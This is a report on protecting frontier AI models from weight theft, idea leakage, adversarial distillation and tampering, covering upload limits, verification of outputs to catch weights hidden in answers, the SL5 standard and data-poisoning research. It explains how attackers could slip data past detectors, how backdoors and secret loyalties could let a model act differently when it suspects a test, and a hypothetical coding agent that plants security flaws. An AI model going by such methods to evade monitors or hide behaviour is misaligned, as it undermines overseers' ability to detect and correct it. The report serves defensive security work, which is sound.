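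The cap on outgoing data has to be enforced outside the servers it limits, because an intruder who controls a server can switch off any limit in its own software. Ryan Greenblatt sketched a strong version in Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In his design, every cable enters the data centre at one point, and the outgoing cables physically cannot carry more than a set rate. Several simple devices count the outgoing data independently, and they are made by different processes so that one hidden flaw can't affect them all. Guards search everyone who leaves, because someone could carry data out on a drive. Greenblatt is not a security specialist and had not asked one to review the post. The basic idea has since spread, and Rinberg, a researcher who works on detecting weight theft, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits.

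The cap is much less useful for a busy service. If the service produces a trillion tokens a day at 4 bytes each, it sends customers 4 terabytes a day, or about 46 megabytes a second. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would block more than 99% of this traffic. A cap high enough to serve the customers would let a thief copy 2 terabytes of weights in half a day.

Customers would notice if an attacker took over all the traffic, but an attacker could still leak the weights gradually by hiding a little data in each conversation. One commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calculated that hiding 128 bytes in each session, at a billion sessions a month, would leak a 0.64-terabyte model in five and a half months.

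Greenblatt's main proposal is to compress the outgoing text. The strong model runs in an inner data centre. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, runs both there and in an outer data centre. Both copies of the weaker model make the same prediction for each token, so the inner centre only has to send enough information to correct that prediction. If the weaker model gave the correct token a probability close to 1, the correction takes almost no data. The outer centre reconstructs the full text and sends it to the customer.

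Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far this kind of compression can go. Ordinary answers shrank to about 7% of their original size. When the model first rewrote its answer more briefly, the result was about 3%. The table applies these percentages to the illustrative service and shows how long 2 terabytes would take if a thief could use every outgoing bit:

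| How the service sends a trillion tokens a day | Data sent per day | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, at 4 bytes per token | 4 TB | Half a day |
| Compressed, with the wording unchanged | About 290 GB | 7 days |
| Rewritten more briefly, then compressed | About 120 GB | 17 days |
| At Greenblatt's optimistic guess of 0.1 bits per token | 12.5 GB | 160 days |

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a more radical method, in which a small model drafted an answer, asked a large model ten yes-or-no questions and revised its draft, so that only ten bits had to cross the boundary. On easier tests, this corrected between 23% and 72% of the answers that the small model had got wrong and the large one right, and on harder tests between 7% and 38%. These rates are too low for a developer to replace its best model's full answers with this method yet. Much of the improvement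 also came from the small model revising its draft without help. On one set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23% with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

A developer can also send less data out of the data centre. Customers already have their own prompts, so the service doesn't need to return them, and it can keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on machines in the same building.

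Whether all this is enough depends on how much output a model produces over its lifetime. Greenblatt argues that a company that spent far more on running its best model than on training it would have done better to train a better one. A common rule for efficient training uses about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). If customers received as many tokens as the model was trained on, they would receive 20 tokens per parameter. At 0.1 bits per token, that is 2 bits, while a parameter often takes up 16, so the output would be smaller than the weights. If customers received a hundred times as many tokens, the output would be about 12 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt considers both possible and calls the ratio of customer tokens to training tokens the main uncertainty. The argument also fails for cheap, popular models, which produce far more output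 for their size.

In 2024, Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Only the developers have the usage figures that would improve these guesses.

### Finding weights hidden in a model's answers

If a developer can't lower its cap far enough, it can try to make the permitted traffic harder to abuse. An attacker who controls a server can hide data in ordinary text, because a language model usually has several plausible next tokens and the choice among them can encode part of a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect data hidden like this.

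A language model picks its tokens at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If a separate, trusted machine runs the same prompt with the same seed, it should produce the same text, and any difference suggests tampering. Checking a text is faster than generating it, because the machine can process the finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. However, even servers that haven't been tampered with don't match perfectly, because chips add up numbers in slightly different orders, and the tiny rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are almost tied.

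Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimated how often such mismatches occur without an attack, and flagged tokens that those mismatches couldn't explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the rate of false alarms as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even the lower rate, applied to each token, would wrongly flag 100 million tokens a day on a service that produces a trillion.

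Verification also makes the theft more expensive. As a commenter on *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* pointed out, an attacker who collects the hidden data through customer accounts has to pay for the answers. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most 17.6 bits, so sending 1 terabyte takes at least 450 billion tokens, or about $11 million at the commenter's price of $25 per million. If verification leaves only 0.5% of that capacity, the bill rises to more than $2 billion, and training a rival model might be cheaper. But shrinking the weights sixteenfold would cut the bill to about $140 million, which is within an OC5 budget. An attacker who could read the server's logs wouldn't have to pay for the answers.

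The method did much worse in a later test. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, set it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Against a simple attacker who didn't know the seed, it missed every attack and raised an alarm on all the honest traffic. The attacker chose only likely tokens, which the method classed as suspicious rather than dangerous, while honest rounding differences sometimes produced unlikely tokens, which it classed as dangerous. The original paper had not specified when to raise an alarm, so the test is evidence against one obvious rule more than against replaying answers in general.

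Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' own detector judges whole answers and accumulates weak evidence. It asks whether an answer contains a mismatch that a near-tie can't easily explain. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the detector multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and *λ* is 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic these changes balance out, because 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. A score that honest traffic doesn't push upwards on average has at most one chance in 200 of ever reaching 200, however long the detector runs, so the alarm sounds at 200. The real detector averages seven such scores. Allowing for errors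 in estimating *q*, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%.

In tests on four models with up to 32 billion parameters, this detector caught the simple attacker every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed could do better by hiding data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The detector caught this attacker on one model when they hid 0.026 bits per token, but on another it caught nothing within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's answers contained many mismatches even without hidden data. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration.

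At 0.030 bits per token, the service that produces a trillion tokens a day would leak less than 4 gigabytes a day, so stealing 2 terabytes would take about a year and a half. That may be too slow to be worthwhile unless the thief can shrink the weights first. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens. Verification can therefore slow the theft of weights a great deal but can't protect small secrets on the same server.

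### What the SL5 standard requires

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard for withstanding the top operations of leading states (OC5). Thiergart and colleagues lead the task force, which has about 100 people on its technical side.

The draft covers only the requirements that take years to meet. A chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, and a developer can't put up a shielded building or assemble a vetted workforce in a few weeks. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, without committing them to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The remaining requirements will come mostly from existing US government standards.

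The institute thinks SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research if work continues on the default path. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If that forecast is right, even a task force that met its target could be a year late.

The draft assumes a developer that gets more value from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. Such a developer could run the model on an air-gapped network and would largely avoid the difficulty of serving customers a trillion tokens a day. Inside this network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", which run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, which should make theft too slow to be practical even if nobody notices it. The draft doesn't specify the limit. According to the draft, this only works if the weights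 are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep outputs small, the protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could carry it out.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and larger data transfers have to go on encrypted drives. This may rule out training a model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly. Researchers also can't type code and run it directly in an enclave, though they can experiment more freely in the wider network.

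The AI chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Data arrives encrypted, and only the chip decrypts it. The chip, not the host computer, controls which memory is locked. It also encrypts what it sends to other chips, runs only signed code and resists physical tampering.

Present chips don't fully protect model weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protection may reach the weights. Chipmakers also don't claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attacks. Nor do these designs prevent an attacker from combining individually harmless, approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses the last problem by having the chip's firmware check the order of operations. Alternatively, a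 developer could run only large, fixed blocks of code that somebody has verified as a whole. This would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules that American intelligence agencies follow for rooms where people handle secret material. The protected area is a continuous shell, without windows unless the safety code requires them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and people enter through double doors that stop one person from following another. Shielding has to block electromagnetic side channels. The racks for the most sensitive machines need a further shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its own machine's emissions.

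The company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Applicants complete a private-sector version of the form that American officials fill in for a security clearance, and at the top two levels the company also interviews them and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Staff at the upper levels have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the top accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. These are heavy demands to make of researchers whom rival companies are also trying to hire.

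The draft requires developers to keep an inventory of their suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays. They should use more than one supplier where they can. Links between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Outside data also counts as a supply, and developers must isolate it until they have screened it for content designed to compromise a model.

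Thiergart and colleagues list three main unanswered questions: whether a private company can vet people well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, and whether any long-distance link can be secure against a leading state. Suitable chips may not be available in time, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The draft contains no measures specific to a misaligned model, though many of its defences against spies would also restrict one.

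### Nevo's proposal for a national effort

Nevo argues that companies won't reach SL5 on their own, partly because much of the harm would fall on others, for example if a foreign state planted a backdoor to use in wartime. A company that spends heavily on security will also fall behind competitors that don't.

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year programme across American government agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help developers examine their software for flaws, a large task because a leading company's code can run to billions of lines. DARPA would fund tools for rewriting insecure code and for proving mathematically that programs behave as intended. The government would release some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering, which it has so far been reluctant to share. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware and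 software come from, and people with access to sensitive systems would undergo new screening.

The most expensive part is a data centre that meets SL5. Nevo says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the strongest states. The government would begin with a feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. A pilot site could also house a model that was trained elsewhere and only then turned out to be dangerous. A full-scale centre would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and run it with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

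The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't imitate such operations, so these exercises would provide evidence about SL5 that a developer can't buy.

Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to make strong security available without requiring anyone to use it immediately, and argues that this wouldn't slow AI development. That is plausible for research and chip features, but less so for the data centre, which would cost tens of billions before anyone knows whether the country will need it. The pilots would reduce that risk. Government ownership could also settle some of the task force's doubts about vetting, but it would give one government much more control over the most capable models.

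### Whether any defence can stop the strongest states

People in this debate disagree about whether a developer with enough money and time could stop an OC5 operation, but none of them claims that a developer could do so today.

People who doubt that model weights can be protected from a leading state argue that the state may have spent decades gaining access to suppliers, and that a defender can't inspect every component of every chip. The state can also work through a company's employees. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest that a private company could feasibly run, yet they doubt that it is enough without the government's help. Two-person rules fail if both people work for the same state. Each added protection also brings more software and hardware, which may have flaws of their own.

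A state could also benefit from the weights without copying them. Greenblatt notes that an attacker could take over the data centre and run the model there without supervision. Greenblatt thinks this is much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause enormous problems.

The optimists' best argument is that the weights are so large that a simple device capping outgoing data can limit the loss even after an attacker has beaten every other defence. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research can set the cap very low. The remaining route is physical theft, which guards and searches can make difficult, though a state with accomplices on the staff could still manage it.

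An imperfect defence can also be worthwhile. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that if a theft takes months or years, the stolen model may no longer be valuable. A leading state can mount only a few top-priority operations at a time, so a defence that forces it to use one for each theft protects the models it wants less. The state may also hold back if it expects retaliation. The specialists in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI as more important than any technical measure, which suggests that they don't expect technical defences to be enough.

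Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. The doubters are probably right that SL5 can't guarantee a determined state will never obtain the weights, though RAND never claimed that it could. The case for SL5 is much stronger if the goal is to make most thefts slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, at least for a model that doesn't serve the public. Even that goal depends on chips that withstand physical attack and a way to identify employees who are working for someone else, and nobody has demonstrated either.

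A funder can choose projects before the dispute is settled. Better egress limits, output verification and chip security are worth backing even if SL5 proves impossible, because they would also hinder ordinary state operations, which are far more common. A full-scale SL5 data centre would be a much worse investment if the doubters are right, so funders should wait for the results of the pilots and the NSA's attacks on them before backing one.

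## Protecting research ideas and stopping copying through model outputs

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can still obtain its abilities by learning the developer's methods and building a similar model, or by buying access to the model and training its own on the answers. Egress limits, which restrict how much data can leave the data centre, stop neither approach, because some methods are short enough to fit in a text message and the developer intentionally sends the answers to customers.

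### An insight that fits in a few lines of code

Gradient clipping, one of the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, shows how small an insight can be. It has been public for more than a decade. At each step of training, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction to move each weight. Occasionally the gradient becomes enormous, and one huge step can ruin the training run. To prevent this, the developer sets a maximum length *c*. Whenever the length of the gradient *g*, written |*g*|, exceeds *c*, the software replaces *g* with

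*g* × *c* / |*g*|.

For example, the gradient (30, 40) has a length of 50. If the maximum is 5, the software multiplies both numbers by one tenth and gets (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The weights move in the same direction but only a tenth as far.

If this idea were still secret, an employee could reveal it in one sentence, or a visitor could photograph it on a whiteboard. The code is about a hundred bytes long. Limiting outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second would make stealing 2 terabytes of weights take 231 days, but this code could be sent in a thousandth of a second.

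Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because researchers found better algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. A large training pipeline is harder to steal than a short formula, and an idea that three people know is safer than one that every engineer uses. Outsiders can also work out some insights from the product. For instance, once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works.

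### How research ideas leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Thirty-eight of them come from the earlier study. The six new ones are:

- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation, perhaps at a conference;
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
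- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows.

Several of the 44 are feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than the attacker's skill. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. Reading screens is also easy. In experiments from 2016, testers at 46 companies in eight countries obtained sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiments are old and did not focus on AI developers, but open-plan offices and shared workspaces still carry the same risk.

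A developer's own AI tools can leak ideas too. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the files containing it. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in the widely used coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat let an attacker extract source code and passwords from private projects.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 indictment of a Chinese national who had worked for a major American technology firm as an example of theft by employees. According to prosecutors, the employee uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a technology company. Prosecution may deter others, but a rival keeps what it has already learned. Court cases probably also give a misleading picture of how ideas leak, because uploading files leaves records that investigators can find, while an employee who remembers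 a method and uses it in a new job leaves very little evidence.

### Compartments and the five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. In their example, a developer's training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs, and a researcher on the data team has to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of training data.

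Without compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and anyone who breaks into any of those people's accounts then has it. At ISL2, the second of the five insight security levels, the training team's leader sends the researcher only a summary of how the mix of data affects efficiency, so an intruder in the researcher's account doesn't get the recipe.

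Higher levels enforce the same separation more strictly. At ISL3, each compartment has a codename, and software records what passes between compartments and flags unusual requests. At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker identifying the recipient, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on the request, a security officer reviews the answer, and two people deliver it on a drive.

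Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it:

| Level | Attacker withstood | Main additions | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Test models kept off the public internet, intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers (OC2) | Sharing only with those who need to know, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
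| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments, background screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable, with no personal devices or USB drives for research |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Air-gapped networks, separate encryption keys, shielded and soundproofed rooms | Limits on travel, publication and remote work |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Physically isolated facilities, security clearances, separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work, and no discussion outside secure areas |

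Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet most of ISL1 and ISL2, and that ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defence contractors do now. ISL4 and ISL5 would change researchers' working lives.

At ISL4, staff need approval for international travel, and those with the most sensitive access must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, not from hotels or shared workspaces. The company reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. It also monitors staff's movements, meetings and communications for unusual patterns.

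At ISL5, employees may not discuss a protected insight outside the secure area, even in a private conversation. The company may forbid some trips and require people to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. This restriction is especially harmful to AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

Some of the conventional cybersecurity experts consulted for the study doubted the need for shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Both sides generally accepted that strict rules would improve security and be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify the expense. Only one of the 20 participants is listed as an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence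 about how spies operate than about how much the rules would slow research.

A developer does not have to protect its ideas as strongly as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a developer that aims for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Protecting weights more strongly is a sensible starting point for most developers, since a few isolated servers are much easier to guard than everything their researchers say and write.

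### How distillation works

Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. A company sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, in which a rival extracts a model's abilities without permission.

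Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful for copying a model, because the student model can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. Developers therefore have a reason to hide the reasoning from customers.

The student model only imitates the teacher. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, and the student may perform poorly on tasks that the prompts did not cover. But distillation is cheap and hard to spot. Suppose a rival collects 10 billion tokens over a year from a service that produces a trillion a day. At $25 per million, those tokens would cost $250,000. They would make up about 0.003% of the service's output that year, so no practical cap on outgoing data would prevent the rival from collecting them.

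### The American accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations against each:

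| Company | What the agencies allege | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and training data, and tried prompt injection against Claude Code | Not given |
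| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not claim that the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

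According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already made these accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by April, when the White House published a memo on the subject. The September advisory added much more detail about methods and targets. However, the American developers gain if their Chinese competitors lose access or face sanctions, and outsiders cannot check the claims without the developers' account records.

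### What developers can do to detect it

Google Cloud advises companies that sell access to models to monitor usage for patterns typical of distillation. The September advisory describes several, such as fraudulent accounts, one account used from many internet addresses, and prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning. For example, someone distilling a model may ask it to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it has just given.

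The Next Web reports that distillers avoid detection by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying details, and through grey-market proxies known as transfer stations. If a developer blocks one route, the operators' systems automatically switch to another. The developer may see only a reseller's account, with the distiller's prompts mixed in with those of ordinary customers. This is one reason the agencies want companies to share information about such campaigns.

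Technical flaws can also undermine a developer's precautions. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a reported flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which might make distillation cheaper.

False alarms limit how aggressively a developer can respond to suspected distillation. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so banning every flagged account would ban about 11 honest customers for every distiller.

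The agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would receive worse answers with no way of knowing. Covert changes could also spoil outside safety tests, because a researcher who sends thousands of unusual prompts may look like a distiller. A better first response would be to limit suspicious accounts openly and ask their owners to prove who they are. Honest customers could then appeal, though distillers would also learn that the developer had noticed them.

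### How much distillation contributes to rival models

The American agencies call distillation the "core, not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. But The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about whether companies such as Moonshot depend on distillation as much as their accusers claim.

What a model learns after its initial training can matter far more than the amount of data suggests. A few billion tokens from a rival would be a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that fairly small, carefully chosen datasets can make a model much more reliable in a particular field. Distillation could therefore explain much of a student model's skill at coding and very little of its general knowledge.

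DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million has caused similar confusion. The agencies say it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The figure was therefore never a fair measure of the cost of building such a model, with or without distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms, in which they include distillation from reasoning models. A company can distil its own models as well as a competitor's.

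The most dangerous abilities may be harder to distil than ordinary ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of browser attack in the British and American institutes' test, whereas the best closed models often did. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, its distillation did not pass on this ability. This may be because commercial models refuse many such requests, so a distiller has few answers to collect. But this is a single test, and a distiller who found a dependable jailbreak might do better.

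Only the accused companies could produce the clearest evidence, by training the same model with and without the disputed data. Outsiders could watch whether Chinese models fall further behind as American developers tighten access. However, the United States has also restricted access to advanced chips, so it would be hard to tell which measure had caused a wider gap.

### Whether ideas can stay secret when people change jobs

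Researchers who leave a developer take their knowledge with them, even if the developer keeps its weights. Confidentiality agreements help least with knowledge that people don't recognise as secret, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that many leavers won't know which parts of their expertise are proprietary. Compartments limit how much each leaver can reveal, but a competitor can still hire several people from different compartments and combine what they know.

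Secrecy is therefore more likely to delay rivals than to keep an idea from them for good. As a rough estimate, if a secret method halves the computing power needed to train a model, rivals whose algorithms improve at the historical rate would take about eight months to achieve the same saving in other ways. Some ideas give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

Imposing ISL4 restrictions on hundreds of people makes little sense if the idea being protected is one that rivals will discover within weeks. Stronger protection is easier to justify for an insight that few people know, that outsiders can't infer from the product, and that would make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. Methods for improving a finished model deserve particular attention because a small group could apply them to an open-weight model without paying for a large training run.

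### What secrecy costs safety research and oversight

Some ideas make models both more capable and safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss one example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They point out that anyone who had stolen the method before publication could have made every later model more useful and better aligned. If it had stayed secret, its inventors would have kept a commercial advantage, but other developers would have lacked a way to make their models behave better. The study takes no position on which insights developers should share.

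Strict secrecy would also make outside oversight harder. ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute could still test an American model under such rules, but it might not learn how the developer had trained it. Testers would then find it harder to judge whether a model that behaved well in a test usually behaved that way or had been trained for the test.

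Employees confined to one compartment may not notice that their work is dangerous when combined with another team's. The developer could give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment, but spies would then have an obvious group to recruit, and ISL5 forbids such access to the most sensitive compartments. Monitoring communications may also discourage people from reporting problems. ISL2 already requires protection for whistleblowers, and a developer that adopts ISL4 surveillance should keep whistleblowers' reports from the team that investigates leaks.

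Readers can learn from a description of how a model failed a safety test without knowing the model's training recipe. A developer can therefore keep its recipes secret and still publish most safety findings, if its publication review has a deadline and someone outside the security team can overrule a refusal to publish. A funder that pays for work to protect research ideas could make both safeguards a condition of the grant.

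## Preventing hidden tampering with models

Chaver's shortlist includes tampering with models alongside theft, and the IAPS report *AI Integrity* argues that governments and companies have neglected tampering compared with theft. Unlike a thief, someone who secretly alters a model can rely on its owner to run it, sell it and vouch for it. A developer that discovers tampering has to doubt everything the model has done, whereas a theft still leaves it with a working model.

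*AI Integrity* describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese operatives poison the training data of an American coding agent. The agent then adds subtle security flaws whenever it appears to be working on American software. The developer finds out nine months later, by which time the agent has written nearly all of the country's new code and nobody can tell which parts are safe.

Banerjee, who co-wrote the report, doubts that this attack would go unnoticed. A behaviour that appears in all American code would probably show up in testing before release. One that appears only after an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but affects only software that contains the phrase. A state could still use this method against a few valuable targets by planting the phrase in systems it has already broken into.

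### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run. According to *AI Integrity*, ordinary performance tests should reveal it, but Banerjee warns that an attack could damage real work without lowering test scores. Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, similarly destroyed Iranian centrifuges while the operators' instruments showed normal readings.

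Other attacks make the model serve the attacker. The crudest kind gives the model a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking it many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a specific trigger appears. A secret loyalty benefits a particular person or organisation and doesn't have to depend on a fixed trigger.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes such attacks by how many situations activate the hidden behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple backdoor has one trigger and one fixed response. At the other extreme, a model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods. The attacker could then avoid choosing between behaviour that activates widely and behaviour that is hard to detect, because the model could hold back whenever a conversation looked like a test.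 It is an open question whether anyone can build such a model with current methods.

Hidden favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. An investigator who finds such behaviour can't assume that somebody planted it.

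### Who could tamper with a model, and when

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pre-training teaches it from an enormous collection of mostly public text, and post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn it into a useful assistant. An attacker could intervene at either stage or after training has finished:

| Stage | Form of attack | Who could attempt it | Main difficulty for the attacker |
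|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Publishing poisoned text for the developer to collect | Anyone, including terrorist groups | Filters may remove the text, or later training may undo its effect |
| Post-training | Altering private examples or ratings | Insiders, states with access to the company, or a misaligned AI agent that helps with training | Getting access without leaving evidence |
| Release and use | Replacing the approved weights with a poisoned version | Anyone with enough access to the developer's servers | Comparison with a trusted copy reveals the change |

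*AI Integrity* considers states the most likely attackers because they have strong motives, large budgets and a history of sabotage. It rates insiders as moderately likely attackers and singles out senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed. Ordinary criminals have less reason to try, since they would usually make more money from ransomware. These ratings are judgements, since hardly any attacks are known.

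Public text can create a working backdoor in a commercial model, though it is unclear whether the best-known real cases were deliberate. According to *AI Integrity*, a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Banerjee's earlier post describes a similar weakness in Grok 4, which had learned from Pliny's many published jailbreaks to drop its safeguards in response to a short phrase. Banerjee called that case inadvertent and knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories.

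There is less evidence that attempts to spread political bias have worked. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites, has published millions of articles in a form that suits AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model's behaviour. Chatbots sometimes cite the sites, but mostly when they search the web for topics with few reliable sources.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

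Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a large model takes about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

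Producing gibberish is much simpler than anything a spy would want a model to do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data. Souly and colleagues also found, in a separate test, that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

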